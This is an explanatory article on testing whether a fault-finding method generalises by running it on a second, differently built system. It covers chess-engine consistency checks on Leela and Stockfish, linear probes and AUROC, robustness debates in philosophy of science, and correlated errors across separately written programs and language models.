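# Using a second, differently built system to test whether a probing method generalises

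## Probing methods, test systems and the question a second system answers

A probing method is a procedure that looks for faults or hidden states in a learned system, using either the system's outputs or its internal activity. Researchers usually develop such a method on a single system, so it remains unclear whether it works on others. For example, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays better than any human. One of their tests took a position from a master-level game and swapped the two sides, so that White received Black's set-up and Black received White's. This changes only the colour of the pieces, so an engine should score both positions alike. Leela did so for nearly all positions, but for a few the two scores differed clearly, which means that the engine had misjudged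 at least one position of the pair.

The swap might reveal faults in chess engines generally, or it might expose only a quirk of Leela, perhaps in its network or the way it searches. To find out, Fluri and colleagues ran the same tests on Stockfish, an engine that searches and scores positions differently, and found failures there too. Here Leela is the *first system*, on which the researchers developed their method, and Stockfish is the *second system*, a differently built one on which they then tried it. A *cross-system check* means running a probing method on a second system to learn whether it works beyond the first.

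### Two things that can generalise

In machine learning, "generalise" usually describes a system that does well on inputs unlike those in its training. Leela learned chess from games against itself, so one test of whether it generalises is how well it scores positions that such games seldom produce, such as boards with several pieces a side and no pawns. A cross-system check instead tests whether the probing method generalises, meaning whether a procedure that finds faults in one system also finds them in another.

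These questions need different evidence. Fluri and colleagues ran the side-swapping test on 400,000 positions, which is a large sample for judging how often Leela goes wrong. For judging the test itself, the sample is only one engine, and testing Leela on another million positions would not change that. The two questions can also have opposite answers. When the test finds faults in Stockfish, Stockfish has failed to generalise to some inputs, but the test has generalised to a new engine.

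### Finding errors without an answer key

Showing that a system made a mistake normally requires *ground truth*, the correct answer. Nobody has it for most positions that a superhuman chess engine scores. The results of whole games show that the engine plays well, but not which of its individual judgements were wrong, and a grandmaster who disagrees with the engine about a position is more likely to be mistaken than the engine is. A weaker engine's scores can be checked against a stronger engine's, but the strongest engines have no such reference except in endings with very few pieces, which computers have solved.

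Software engineers ran into the same difficulty long before. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) calls it the oracle problem, where a "test oracle" is any procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct. In the survey's example, a program that computes sines returns −0.5365 for the input 12, and the tester has no independent way to look up the value. But the tester knows that sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) for every *x*, so they can run the program on π − 12 and compare the two outputs. If the outputs disagree, the program has a bug, whatever the true value of sin(12). A 1998 report by T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced this technique as metamorphic testing.

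Fluri and colleagues apply the idea to learned systems, under the name *consistency checks*, and give it a general form. Let *f* be the system, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ some inputs, and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ the true answers, which nobody knows. The tester needs a relation P among inputs and a relation Q among answers, both of them simple enough for a human to verify, such that

if P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) holds, then Q(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) holds.

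The tester then searches for inputs that satisfy P but for which the system's answers, *f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ), break Q. If every answer were correct, each *f*(*x*ᵢ) would equal *y*ᵢ and Q would hold, so if Q fails, at least one answer is wrong.

Suppose a chess engine gives each position an *evaluation*, a score from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win) for the player whose turn it is. In one position, White's king is in check and White has only one legal move. Playing it cannot change White's prospects, since White had no choice. P is then "the second position follows from the first by a forced move", and Q is "the two evaluations are equal with opposite signs", because after the move it is Black's turn. If the engine gives 0.40 before the move and −0.10 after it, its evaluations from White's side are 0.40 and 0.10. Whatever the true value is, the two errors add up to at least 0.30, so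 at least one evaluation is off by at least 0.15.

Q can also be an inequality. In another example from Fluri and colleagues, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

When a check fails, it doesn't show which of the answers is wrong. Passing proves very little, since an engine that scored every position 0 would satisfy the forced-move rule perfectly without any knowledge of chess. Another rule in the chess study requires that an evaluation stay the same when the engine's own recommended move is played, but a small drift is normal because each move brings the end of the game nearer and removes a little uncertainty. A *violation* is therefore a set of related inputs on which the answers break the rule by more than a stated threshold. Fluri and colleagues report six thresholds for the chess tests,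 from 0.05 to 1.0.

### How Leela and Stockfish choose a move

Any chess engine must search possible continuations and score the positions it reaches. Leela and Stockfish divide the effort between these tasks very differently.

Leela is an open-source re-creation of DeepMind's program AlphaZero and relies on a large neural network. For each position, the network produces a *policy*, which is a probability for every legal move, and a *value*, which is a forecast of the game's result. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 191 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This version is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and it treats the 64 squares much as a language model treats the words of a text.

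The network steers a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The search grows a tree of continuations one position at a time; each position it examines is a *search node*. The network scores the new position, and the search passes that score back up the line of moves that led there. To decide where to look next from a position *s*, the search computes a total for every legal move *a* and follows the move with the highest one. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, give the formula:

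*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *C* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*Q* is the average value that the search has found so far after the move, and *P* is the policy's probability for the move. *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of visits to that move, *N*(*s*) is the total number of visits to all moves from *s*, and *C* sets how much the search explores. In an example with *C* = 1 and nine visits so far, move A has had eight visits, with an average value of 0.10 and a policy probability of 0.6. Move B has had one visit, with an average value of 0.25 and a policy probability of 0.2. The total for A is 0.10 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.30, and for B it is 0.25 + 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.55, so the next visit goes to B. As a move gets more visits, its policy probability matters less and its average value matters more. At the end of the search, the engine plays the move with the most visits, according to *The Algorithm Is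 Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of one of Leela's networks.

Stockfish uses alpha-beta search. It follows continuations to a certain *depth*, counted in single moves by either player, and then starts again with a greater depth. The method saves work by skipping replies that cannot affect the result. For example, once Stockfish has established that move A secures at least 0.20, it can drop move B as soon as it finds one reply that brings B's score down to −0.50, because the opponent's other replies could only make B worse. Stockfish's variant, principal variation search, treats the first move in its list as the best, quickly tests whether each of the others beats it, and searches a move properly only if it passes. Stockfish also cuts off lines that look hopeless and searches moves late in the list less deeply, so a reported depth of 30 does not mean that the engine has examined every line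 that far, as Maharaj and colleagues point out.

Stockfish has to evaluate the position at the end of each line quickly. Older releases used a formula that experts had handcrafted from chess concepts such as piece placement and activity. In 2020 the developers added a small neural network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that the network is fast because a typical move changes little on the board, so the engine has to recompute only part of the network. Users could choose between the formula and the network until the Stockfish team removed the formula in version 16.1.

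DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero searched 60 thousand positions a second and the Stockfish of that time roughly 60 million. The Stockfish team now reports over 500 million for version 18 on the best hardware. A thousand nodes in Leela and a thousand nodes in Stockfish are therefore very different amounts of computation, although the engines are close in strength. Stockfish usually wins championships, but Monroe and colleagues report that Leela, with its new network, beat it in the final of one knockout tournament.

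Engines built so differently can fail on different positions. Maharaj and colleagues gave both a corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle, an endgame problem in which White appears to be losing but can force mate in 15 moves. Stockfish 14 found the winning first move after searching about 1.9 billion positions. Leela did not find it in 60 million, which the researchers estimated was 34 times its fair share of computing power. Leela's policy had given the winning move a probability of 7.4% and one of the captures 15.8%, and its search then spent 92.5% of its positions on that capture. When the researchers supplied the first move, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million positions, against around 500 million for Stockfish. Leela's way of searching therefore made it miss a move that Stockfish found, though this is a single puzzle and both engines have changed a good deal since 2021.

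Stockfish and Leela have since become less independent. For version 19, the Stockfish team rescored all of the training positions with a strong Leela network. Stockfish's small network therefore learns from Leela's evaluations and could pick up some of Leela's mistakes.

### Linear probes and how to score them

Consistency checks need only a system's outputs, but other probing methods use its internal activations. In a neural network, these are the long lists of numbers that the layers produce when processing an input. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on these activations to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is false. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. In a toy network with two activations, a probe with weights 2 and −1 would turn the activations 0.6 and 0.3 into a score of 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9. Training finds weights that give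 high scores to examples with the property and low scores to examples without it.

A probe this simple can compute little by itself, so if it predicts well, the network probably carries the information in a fairly direct form. Monroe and colleagues mention an early use in chess, in which Thomas McGrath and colleagues used linear probes in 2022 to identify concepts that AlphaZero had learned. Researchers have also tried probes as lie detectors for language models. Unlike a consistency check, a probe needs ground truth, because someone has to label the training examples first.

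Labels are also needed to measure how well a probe works. Suppose a probe gives two false sentences scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and four true sentences scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen false sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. The false sentence scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. An AUROC of 0.5 is what chance would give, and 1 means that every false sentence scores higher than every true one.

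AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but acting on them also requires a threshold. *Balanced accuracy* at a given threshold is the average of the share of false sentences that the probe flags and the share of true sentences that it does not flag. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags one of the two false sentences and leaves three of the four true ones unflagged, so its balanced accuracy is 0.625. Averaging the two shares matters when one group is larger. A probe that never flagged anything would be right about four of the six sentences, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, which is chance level.

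On a second system, AUROC can stay the same while balanced accuracy falls. Suppose the probe scored the same six sentences 0.5 higher on another model. Their order would not change, so the AUROC would still be 0.875. But every score would be above the old threshold, so the probe would flag all six sentences and its balanced accuracy would drop to 0.5. A new threshold of 0.85 would raise balanced accuracy to 0.875.

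## What a result on a second system can show

Fluri and colleagues found failures in both Leela and Stockfish, which is some evidence that their tests work beyond one engine. How much support such a result gives depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. There are at least five possible claims, listed here from weakest to strongest.

1. *The procedure runs on another system.* The second system only has to accept the inputs and return something that the method can use. Any engine that scores positions can take the side-swapping test. A linear probe cannot run on a model that a company offers only through a chat window, because the researcher has no access to the activations.

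2. *It flags something there.* The researcher has to state how many inputs they tested, what threshold they used and how many violations they found. The threshold can change the picture completely. Leela broke the forced-move rule on 6.3% of the tested positions at a threshold of 0.05, but on only 0.05% of them at a threshold of 0.25.

3. *What it flags is a real fault.* Fluri and colleagues mainly used exact rules, so that every violation guarantees a wrong answer, and accepted that they would miss some errors as a result. But a wrong answer is not always a fault that anyone could repair, since an engine that stops searching after a second will inevitably misjudge some positions. To show a fault, the researcher needs something more, such as a cause in the code or an error that remains when the engine searches for longer. For a probe, the researcher needs labelled examples from the second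 system.

4. *Its scores rank systems.* Both systems must receive the same inputs, answer on the same scale and have comparable time to search. There must also be evidence that fewer violations mean fewer errors, because an engine that scored every position 0 would come first in such a ranking. The order may depend on the rule as well. An engine can do well on one rule and badly on another, as Leela did at the 0.05 threshold: it failed the side-swapping test on 0.4% of positions, but failed on 20.2% when the test rotated or reflected boards without pawns.

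5. *It will work on systems not yet tested.* For this claim each system counts as one observation, so two systems are a very small sample. The researcher needs results from several systems that differ in the ways that future ones are likely to differ, or an explanation of the fault that also applies to those future systems.

A single run on Stockfish can show that a procedure runs there and that it flags something. The stronger claims all need further evidence.

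### Reproduction, replication and cross-system checks

Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) distinguish reproduction from replication in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, using definitions from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine. *Reproduction* means getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions, while *replication* means getting them in a new study that asks the same question but collects its own data.

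Martin and colleagues did both for a 2023 study by Méndez and colleagues, which had tested Stockfish with rules much like those in the Leela study. They first reproduced the study by running the original code on the original positions, with Stockfish 15 searching to a depth of 10. The percentages were almost the same, with small differences because a shift of a few centipawns (hundredths of a pawn, Stockfish's scoring unit) can move a pair of positions across the threshold. For example, Martin and colleagues counted one violation in a game from the 2021 world championship match where Méndez and colleagues had counted four.

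For the replication, Martin and colleagues changed the positions, the search depth and the version of Stockfish. The original set contained many randomly generated positions and checkmate problems, and about 10% of its pairs broke the side-swapping rule even at a loose threshold. When they kept only the positions from real games, the figure fell to about 1%. They also had Stockfish search 21,000 new positions, taken from games on the website Lichess, to a depth of 20. Violations of a rule about reflected boards then almost disappeared for differences above 30 centipawns. The original numbers were reproducible, but they depended heavily on the choice of positions and the depth.

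A cross-system check changes the system under test and may keep everything else, including the inputs. A reproduction can reveal an error in how the first team ran or reported its experiment, a replication can reveal that the result depended on that team's inputs, and a cross-system check can reveal that it depended on the engine. Passing one of these checks does not make up for skipping another. For example, a result might hold for both Leela and Stockfish on positions from real games but fail for both on random positions.

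Martin and colleagues treated reproduction as a precondition for changing anything, and it makes sense to reproduce the original result before a cross-system check too. If a researcher tries a method on Stockfish and finds nothing, a bug in their implementation might be the reason. This is much less likely if the same implementation has already reproduced the published result on Leela.

### Which explanations a second system can exclude

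A *rival explanation* is another reason why the method could have given the result it gave. A second system can help rule out only those rivals that predict a different result on it. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach illustrates this in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) with the discovery of Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of one plant species moving in water. The grains' unusual shape might have explained the movement, so he tried pollen from other plants, and it moved too. A vital force in living matter might also have been the cause, so he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and those moved as well. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin could conclude that the movement came from the liquid itself, whose molecules are in constant motion.

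Each of these experiments nearly repeated earlier ones but changed the one thing that a rival explanation depended on. Testing ten more species of pollen would not have counted against the vital-force explanation, which also predicts that the grains will move.

In an invented example, a consistency check has flagged violations in a chess engine, and a researcher considers three possible causes: a general fault that many engines share, a quirk of this engine, or an effect of limited search, which would appear in any engine that has to stop before it has examined everything. The researcher gives each cause a probability of one third and then runs the check on a second engine. The probability that the check flags the second engine too is 0.9 if the cause is a general fault or limited search, but only 0.1 if it is a quirk of the first engine.

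To calculate the new probabilities with Bayes' rule, the researcher multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of the observed result under that hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of all three. If the check flags the second engine, the products are 0.30, 0.03 and 0.30, which add to 0.63.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of a flag on the second engine | Probability after a flag | Probability after no flag |
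|---|---|---|---|---|
| General fault | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Quirk of the first engine | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Limited search | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

A positive result nearly excludes the quirk, but the general fault and limited search remain tied because a flag was equally likely under both. Testing a third engine would hardly help if the chance of a flag under each explanation stayed the same, since another flag would raise the probability of a general fault only from 0.47 to 0.50. Rerunning the flagged positions with a much longer search would be better. Suppose the violations would persist with a probability of 0.9 if a general fault or a quirk caused them, and 0.1 if limited search did. If they do persist, the probability of a general fault rises from 0.47 to 0.82. Limited search is a serious rival explanation in chess, since Martin and colleagues found that violations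 in Stockfish disappeared when it searched deeply enough.

Schupbach derives the general pattern. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the researcher hopes to support, *H*′ a rival, and *C* a catch-all for every other possibility. *E* stands for the earlier results and *R* for the new one. If *H* makes *R* nearly certain and *H*′ makes it nearly impossible, then

Suppose a probing method gives result *E* on one system and result *R* on a second, differently built system. *H* is the hypothesis being tested, *H*′ is a rival explanation of *E*, and *C* covers the remaining alternatives. If, given *E*, *R* is almost certain under *H* and almost impossible under *H*′, then learning *R* changes the probability of *H* by the factor Pr(*H* | *E*, *R*) / Pr(*H* | *E*) ≈ [Pr(*H*)Pr(*E* | *H*) + Pr(*H*′)Pr(*E* | *H*′) + Pr(*C*)Pr(*E* | *C*)] / [Pr(*H*)Pr(*E* | *H*) + Pr(*C*)Pr(*E*, *R* | *C*)].

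The term for the rival appears in the numerator but not the denominator, so the probability of *H* rises more when the rival was plausible to begin with and had explained the earlier results well, and hardly at all when the rival was far-fetched. In the chess example, let the quirk be *H*′ and limited search be *C*, and suppose that all three hypotheses fitted the earlier results equally well and that limited search also makes *R* certain. The ratio is then 1.5, which raises the probability of the general fault from one third to one half. No second engine can raise it further while limited search predicts the same outcome.

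This formula assumes that only one of the hypotheses can be true, but an engine might have both a general fault and limited search. Schupbach argues that excluding a rival usually supports *H* in such cases too. As long as the rival could explain the earlier results on its own, those results gave little reason to believe *H* as well, but once the rival is excluded, they count in favour of *H*.

### The debate over robustness

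Philosophers of science call a result *robust* if researchers obtain it in several different ways, but they disagree about how much robustness proves. The discussion began in biology with *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966), which pointed out that a faithful model of an ecosystem might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime. Biologists therefore use simplified models, and they cannot always tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models all give the same result, it probably does not depend on any one simplification.

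In one example, Levins used three models to examine the proposition that species in an uncertain environment evolve to cope with a broad range of conditions. The first model allows only a few distinct environments and the second a continuous range. Both calculate the best possible population without including genetics, so Levins added a third model, with one gene in two variants. All three supported the proposition.

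Levins also described a case in which agreement was misleading. In a standard equation for population growth,

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*,

*x* is the size of the population, *r* its rate of increase and *K* the varying number of animals that the environment can support. The equation implies that a high *r* leads to a smaller average population, and a more complicated model with many species of predators and prey gave the same result. But in both models a high *r* also makes the population crash faster when it is too large, which nobody had intended *r* to mean. The result is also fragile, because adding a term −*px* for animals lost to other predators makes the population settle at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), which increases with *r*. The two models agreed because they shared an artefact, and two chess engines could agree for the same reason.

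Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, used probabilities to explain why agreement between methods is valuable. If *m* methods support a conclusion and each is misleading with probability *p*₀, the probability that all of them are misleading is *p*₀ᵐ, provided that they fail independently. With *p*₀ = 0.1, this probability is 0.01 for two methods and 0.001 for three. If the methods always fail together, it stays at 0.1 however many there are. Wimsatt warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when researchers wrongly assume independence. The assumption is doubtful for chess engines, since Stockfish now learns from Leela's evaluations.

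The best-known objection came from Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. They considered a set of models that all imply the same result. If we know that one of the models is true, the result is true. If we know that all of them are false, or do not know whether any is true, their agreement does not prove the result. Biologists are normally in one of these last two situations. Comparing models also involves no new observations of nature, so Orzack and Sober concluded that Levins was proposing a form of confirmation without data.

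In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) objected that this treats each model as simply true or false, when most models are partly true. Levins divided each model into a common core *C* and a variable part *V*. If *C* implies the result when combined with every admissible *V*, then *C* alone implies it. Researchers usually can't try every *V*, but their confidence that *C* implies the result should grow with the range they cover. Whether *C* is true is a separate question, which only observation can answer. In *Robustness Analysis*, Weisberg (2006) also defended the practice, arguing that robust theorems can be confirmed to some degree without direct tests.

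The charge of doing without data is weaker against a cross-system check, because running Stockfish on a position produces an observation that nobody could have deduced from Leela's answer. Levins's reply still points to a problem, however. Agreement between the two engines suggests that the violations come from something they share, but that could be either a general fault or limited search. To distinguish between these, the researcher has to vary the amount of search, just as Levins varied the simplifications.

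Philosophers after Wimsatt often tried to define the right kind of variety as some form of probabilistic independence. Schupbach shows that the Brownian motion experiments do not meet these definitions. Experiments on two kinds of pollen suspended the grains in the same liquid and in the same way, so if one was misleading, the other probably was too. But the second experiment still ruled out the shape of the first plant's pollen as the cause. Schupbach therefore defines variety relative to rival hypotheses. A new test adds variety if the favoured hypothesis predicts that the result will recur and a surviving rival predicts that it will not, which matters much more than how different the two systems are overall.

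Researchers still disagree about how widely Schupbach's account applies. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, sees limits to it when the agreement is between models. Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, argues instead that agreement among models in general confirms a hypothesis in the same way as agreement among experiments. For a cross-system check, which is an experiment, Schupbach's account gives the more practical advice. The researcher should list the rival explanations before choosing the second system and write down what each one predicts for that system.

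### When the method finds nothing

The review *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) counts failures to establish robustness among the useful outcomes. Schupbach mentions a case from microscopy. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed a bag-shaped structure that biologists named the mesosome. Biologists later found that it appeared only with certain ways of preparing the sample, and concluded that the preparation had created it. This conclusion assumes that the other preparations would have preserved a real mesosome.

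When a method finds a fault in the first system but not in the second, the second system may lack the fault, the method may be unable to detect it there, or the researcher may have tested too few inputs.

The number of inputs is the easiest of these to check. Suppose that an engine fails on 1 in 10,000 positions and that the researcher tests 10,000 positions at random. The probability of seeing no failure at all is

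(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

So more than a third of such experiments would miss the fault. To bring this share below 5%, the researcher needs to test about 30,000 positions. In general, if *n* random inputs produce no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level.

Rates this low do occur. In the side-swapping test, Leela's two evaluations differed by more than 0.25 on about 1 position in 10,000. Fluri and colleagues could find such cases because they tested 400,000 pairs. No pair differed by more than 0.75, which suggests that the rate of such large differences is below about 1 in 130,000 for similar positions, though it may not be zero.

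A small sample also weakens the conclusion in the Bayesian example, where a negative result raised the probability of the quirk hypothesis to 0.82. That calculation assumed a 0.9 probability that the check would flag a faulty second engine. If the fault affects 1 in 10,000 positions and the researcher tests only 10,000, that probability falls to 0.63. If the lower figure also applies to limited search, a negative result raises the probability of the quirk hypothesis only to 0.55 and leaves the other two hypotheses at 0.23 each.

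Testing more inputs will not help if the method cannot detect the fault under the chosen settings. Martin and colleagues used Stockfish 15 to evaluate a position from a Magnus Carlsen game and its side-swapped version at successive depths. At depth 20, one side was ahead by 0.66 pawns in the original, and the corresponding side was ahead by 2.17 in the swapped version. At depths 19 and 21, the two evaluations were close enough to pass, so a researcher who had tested this pair only at depth 19 would have reported no violation.

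A researcher can test whether a method detects faults in a second system by planting some there. Software engineers call these *seeded faults*. They serve as a positive control, a case where the researcher already knows that the test should react. Liaqat, Sindhu and Siddiqui (2020), in *Metamorphic Testing of an Artificially Intelligent Chess Game*, planted errors in an open-source chess engine and found 71% of them with their own consistency checks. Some of these were errors that perft, a standard test for chess programs, had missed. Perft counts all the legal sequences of moves of a given length and compares the total with a known value, such as 400 after one move by each side from the starting position. It therefore checks whether the engine generates the right moves, but not whether it chooses well among them.

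A researcher who knows the detection rate of a set of checks can calculate how much a negative result should lower the probability of a fault. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that an engine contains a fault, that the checks would catch such a fault 71% of the time, and that they never raise a false alarm. If the checks find nothing, the probability of a fault falls to 0.5 × 0.29 / (0.5 × 0.29 + 0.5) ≈ 0.22. If the checks caught only 10% of planted faults, the same negative result would lower the probability only to 0.47.

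The detection rate applies only to faults that resemble the planted ones. Programmers can easily plant a wrong sign or a missing condition in the code, but a neural network's misjudgement of a rare kind of position has no single faulty line behind it and may be harder to detect. The researcher should also plant faults in the second engine, since the detection rate from the first may not carry over. If a method catches 70% of the planted faults in the first engine and 35% in the second, it is probably missing more faults in the second, so equal numbers of violations would not mean that the engines are equally reliable.

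## Choosing the second system, and how many systems to test

Leela and Stockfish differ in many ways, as do most pairs of language models. So after listing the rival explanations, a researcher still has to work out which difference tests which explanation.

| Difference | Rival explanation it tests | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The first system's data lacked certain inputs or labelled them wrongly | A network that learned from human games instead of games against itself |
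| Training objective | Training rewarded something other than correct answers | A network that learned to copy evaluations instead of predicting game results |
| Architecture | The fault comes from the way the network processes a position | An older type of Leela network instead of a transformer |
| Search procedure | The search skipped the continuations that mattered | Alpha-beta search instead of Monte Carlo tree search |
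| Developers | One team made a programming error or an unusual choice | An engine from another team, with no shared code |
| Capability | The fault occurs only in systems of about this strength | The same engine with more or fewer search nodes |

The training objective is easy to overlook. Maharaj and colleagues describe how AlphaZero's network learns from games against itself, by making this quantity as small as possible:

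(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the final result of the game and *v* is the network's forecast of it. **π** is the share of search visits that each move received, **p** is the network's policy, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The first term trains the network to predict how games ended, which can differ from the result under correct play. If the engine often mishandles a certain winning endgame in its training games, the network will learn too low a value for it. A network trained to copy evaluations from a deeper search would not undervalue the endgame for this reason, though it will copy the deeper search's errors. If a check flags these endgames in both networks, the first network's objective is probably not the only cause.

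Capability strongly affects consistency. Fluri and colleagues found that when Leela searched a single node, its evaluation changed by more than 0.05 after its own recommended move in 53.9% of positions. With 3,200 nodes, this fell to 6.5%. A much weaker second engine could therefore fail more often simply because it is weaker. To avoid this, Fluri and colleagues adjusted the number of nodes that Stockfish searched until it scored about half the points in at least 1,000 games against Leela.

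### Changing everything at once, or one thing at a time

Switching from Leela to Stockfish changes the search procedure, the architecture and the developers together. If the method still finds faults, the result counts against every rival explanation that attributed its success on Leela to one of those features. If it finds nothing, the researcher learns much less, because any of the changes could be responsible. Changing only one feature makes a failure easier to interpret, since it points to that feature, but a success then excludes only one rival explanation.

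It therefore makes sense to begin with a very different system and, if the method fails there, to work back towards the first system one feature at a time. Suppose that a method finds faults in Leela but not in Stockfish. The researcher could next load Leela's network into Ceres, another engine that can use it, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021). This changes the search program but keeps the network. If the faults disappear, Leela's search program is probably involved. If they remain, the researcher can try a network with another architecture but the same training games. Some pairs of language models also share their training data.

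Changing only one thing between two systems can be hard. Fluri and colleagues ran Stockfish 15.1 with its neural network and again with the handcrafted formula, which changed the evaluation and kept the search algorithm. But to match Leela's strength, Stockfish needed about 81,000 nodes with the network and about 4.1 million with the formula. The formula version was more consistent, but either the formula or the extra search could have been the reason. When the researchers reran it with 81,000 nodes, it was about as inconsistent as the network version or worse. They took this as slight evidence that the amount of search mattered more than the quality of the evaluation.

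In the rerun, the two versions did the same amount of search but were no longer equally strong. The network version would have won most games between them. Researchers can hold either the amount of search or the playing strength constant here, but not both, and should say which they chose.

### Separately written programs can fail together

Systems built by different developers can still share faults. Engineers of safety-critical software once hoped that separate development would prevent this. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a majority vote among the versions decides each output. If the versions fail independently, the majority will almost never be wrong.

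Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

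Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If version *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ and all failures are independent, the probability that at least two versions fail on the same input is

1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ) − Σ *p*ᵢ ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ(1 − *p*ⱼ).

The first product is the probability that no version fails, and the sum is the probability that exactly one does. With the measured failure rates, the formula predicts roughly 130 shared failures in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, and eight versions failed together on two of the inputs. Some of the shared mistakes were natural. For example, programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision.

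Eckhardt and Lee had published a mathematical explanation of such failures in 1985. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input *x*. For a randomly chosen input, the probability that two separately written versions both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If the versions failed independently, there would be only the first term. The second term is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version fails on half of these, and that no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two versions would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs if they failed independently, but they actually do so on 0.25%, a hundred times as many.

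The programmers in this example did not copy from one another. Chess engines can also share faults without copying, since some positions are hard for any engine that must stop searching at some point. A method that finds faults in such positions may well work on many engines, but failures in two of them are not two independent confirmations of the method.

### Language models make many of the same mistakes

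*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both get it wrong. One dataset, from the Helm leaderboard, contained the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions. Each question had three wrong options, so models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard, most questions had ten options. Models picking wrong answers at random would have agreed about 13% of the time, but the average pair agreed 42% of the time.

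The researchers then estimated how much each shared feature contributed. On the Hugging Face data, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. By Kim and colleagues' estimates, two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of their shared errors. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimate is

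0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026 ≈ 0.74.

Choosing a second model from another company therefore removes only a small part of the correlation, and choosing two strong models adds to it.

Models from different companies can be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. The figure was 97% for two of Meta's Llama models, one of which builds on a close relative of the other. Anyone using the Google and Writer models as first and second systems would probably have tested nearly the same model twice.

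Some of this agreement may come from the test questions rather than the models. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error. These effects could explain part of the link with accuracy, but they could hardly explain an agreement of 99.87%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, approached the problem with a measure that corrects for accuracy. It builds on an older one called error consistency:

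κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

*c*_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*_exp is the share expected by chance. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Both models are then wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% expected by chance.

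Error consistency treats any two wrong answers as a match, so two models that were always wrong in different ways would look identical. Goel and colleagues' version counts different wrong answers as a disagreement and also uses the probability each model gave every option. They applied it to 130 models, sorted them into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that a different architecture, such as Mamba instead of a transformer, may not be enough to avoid it.

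A researcher who needs a strong second model should measure how similar its errors are to the first model's, even if the two have different developers and architectures. A weaker model's errors may differ more from the first model's, but then the two models also differ in capability.

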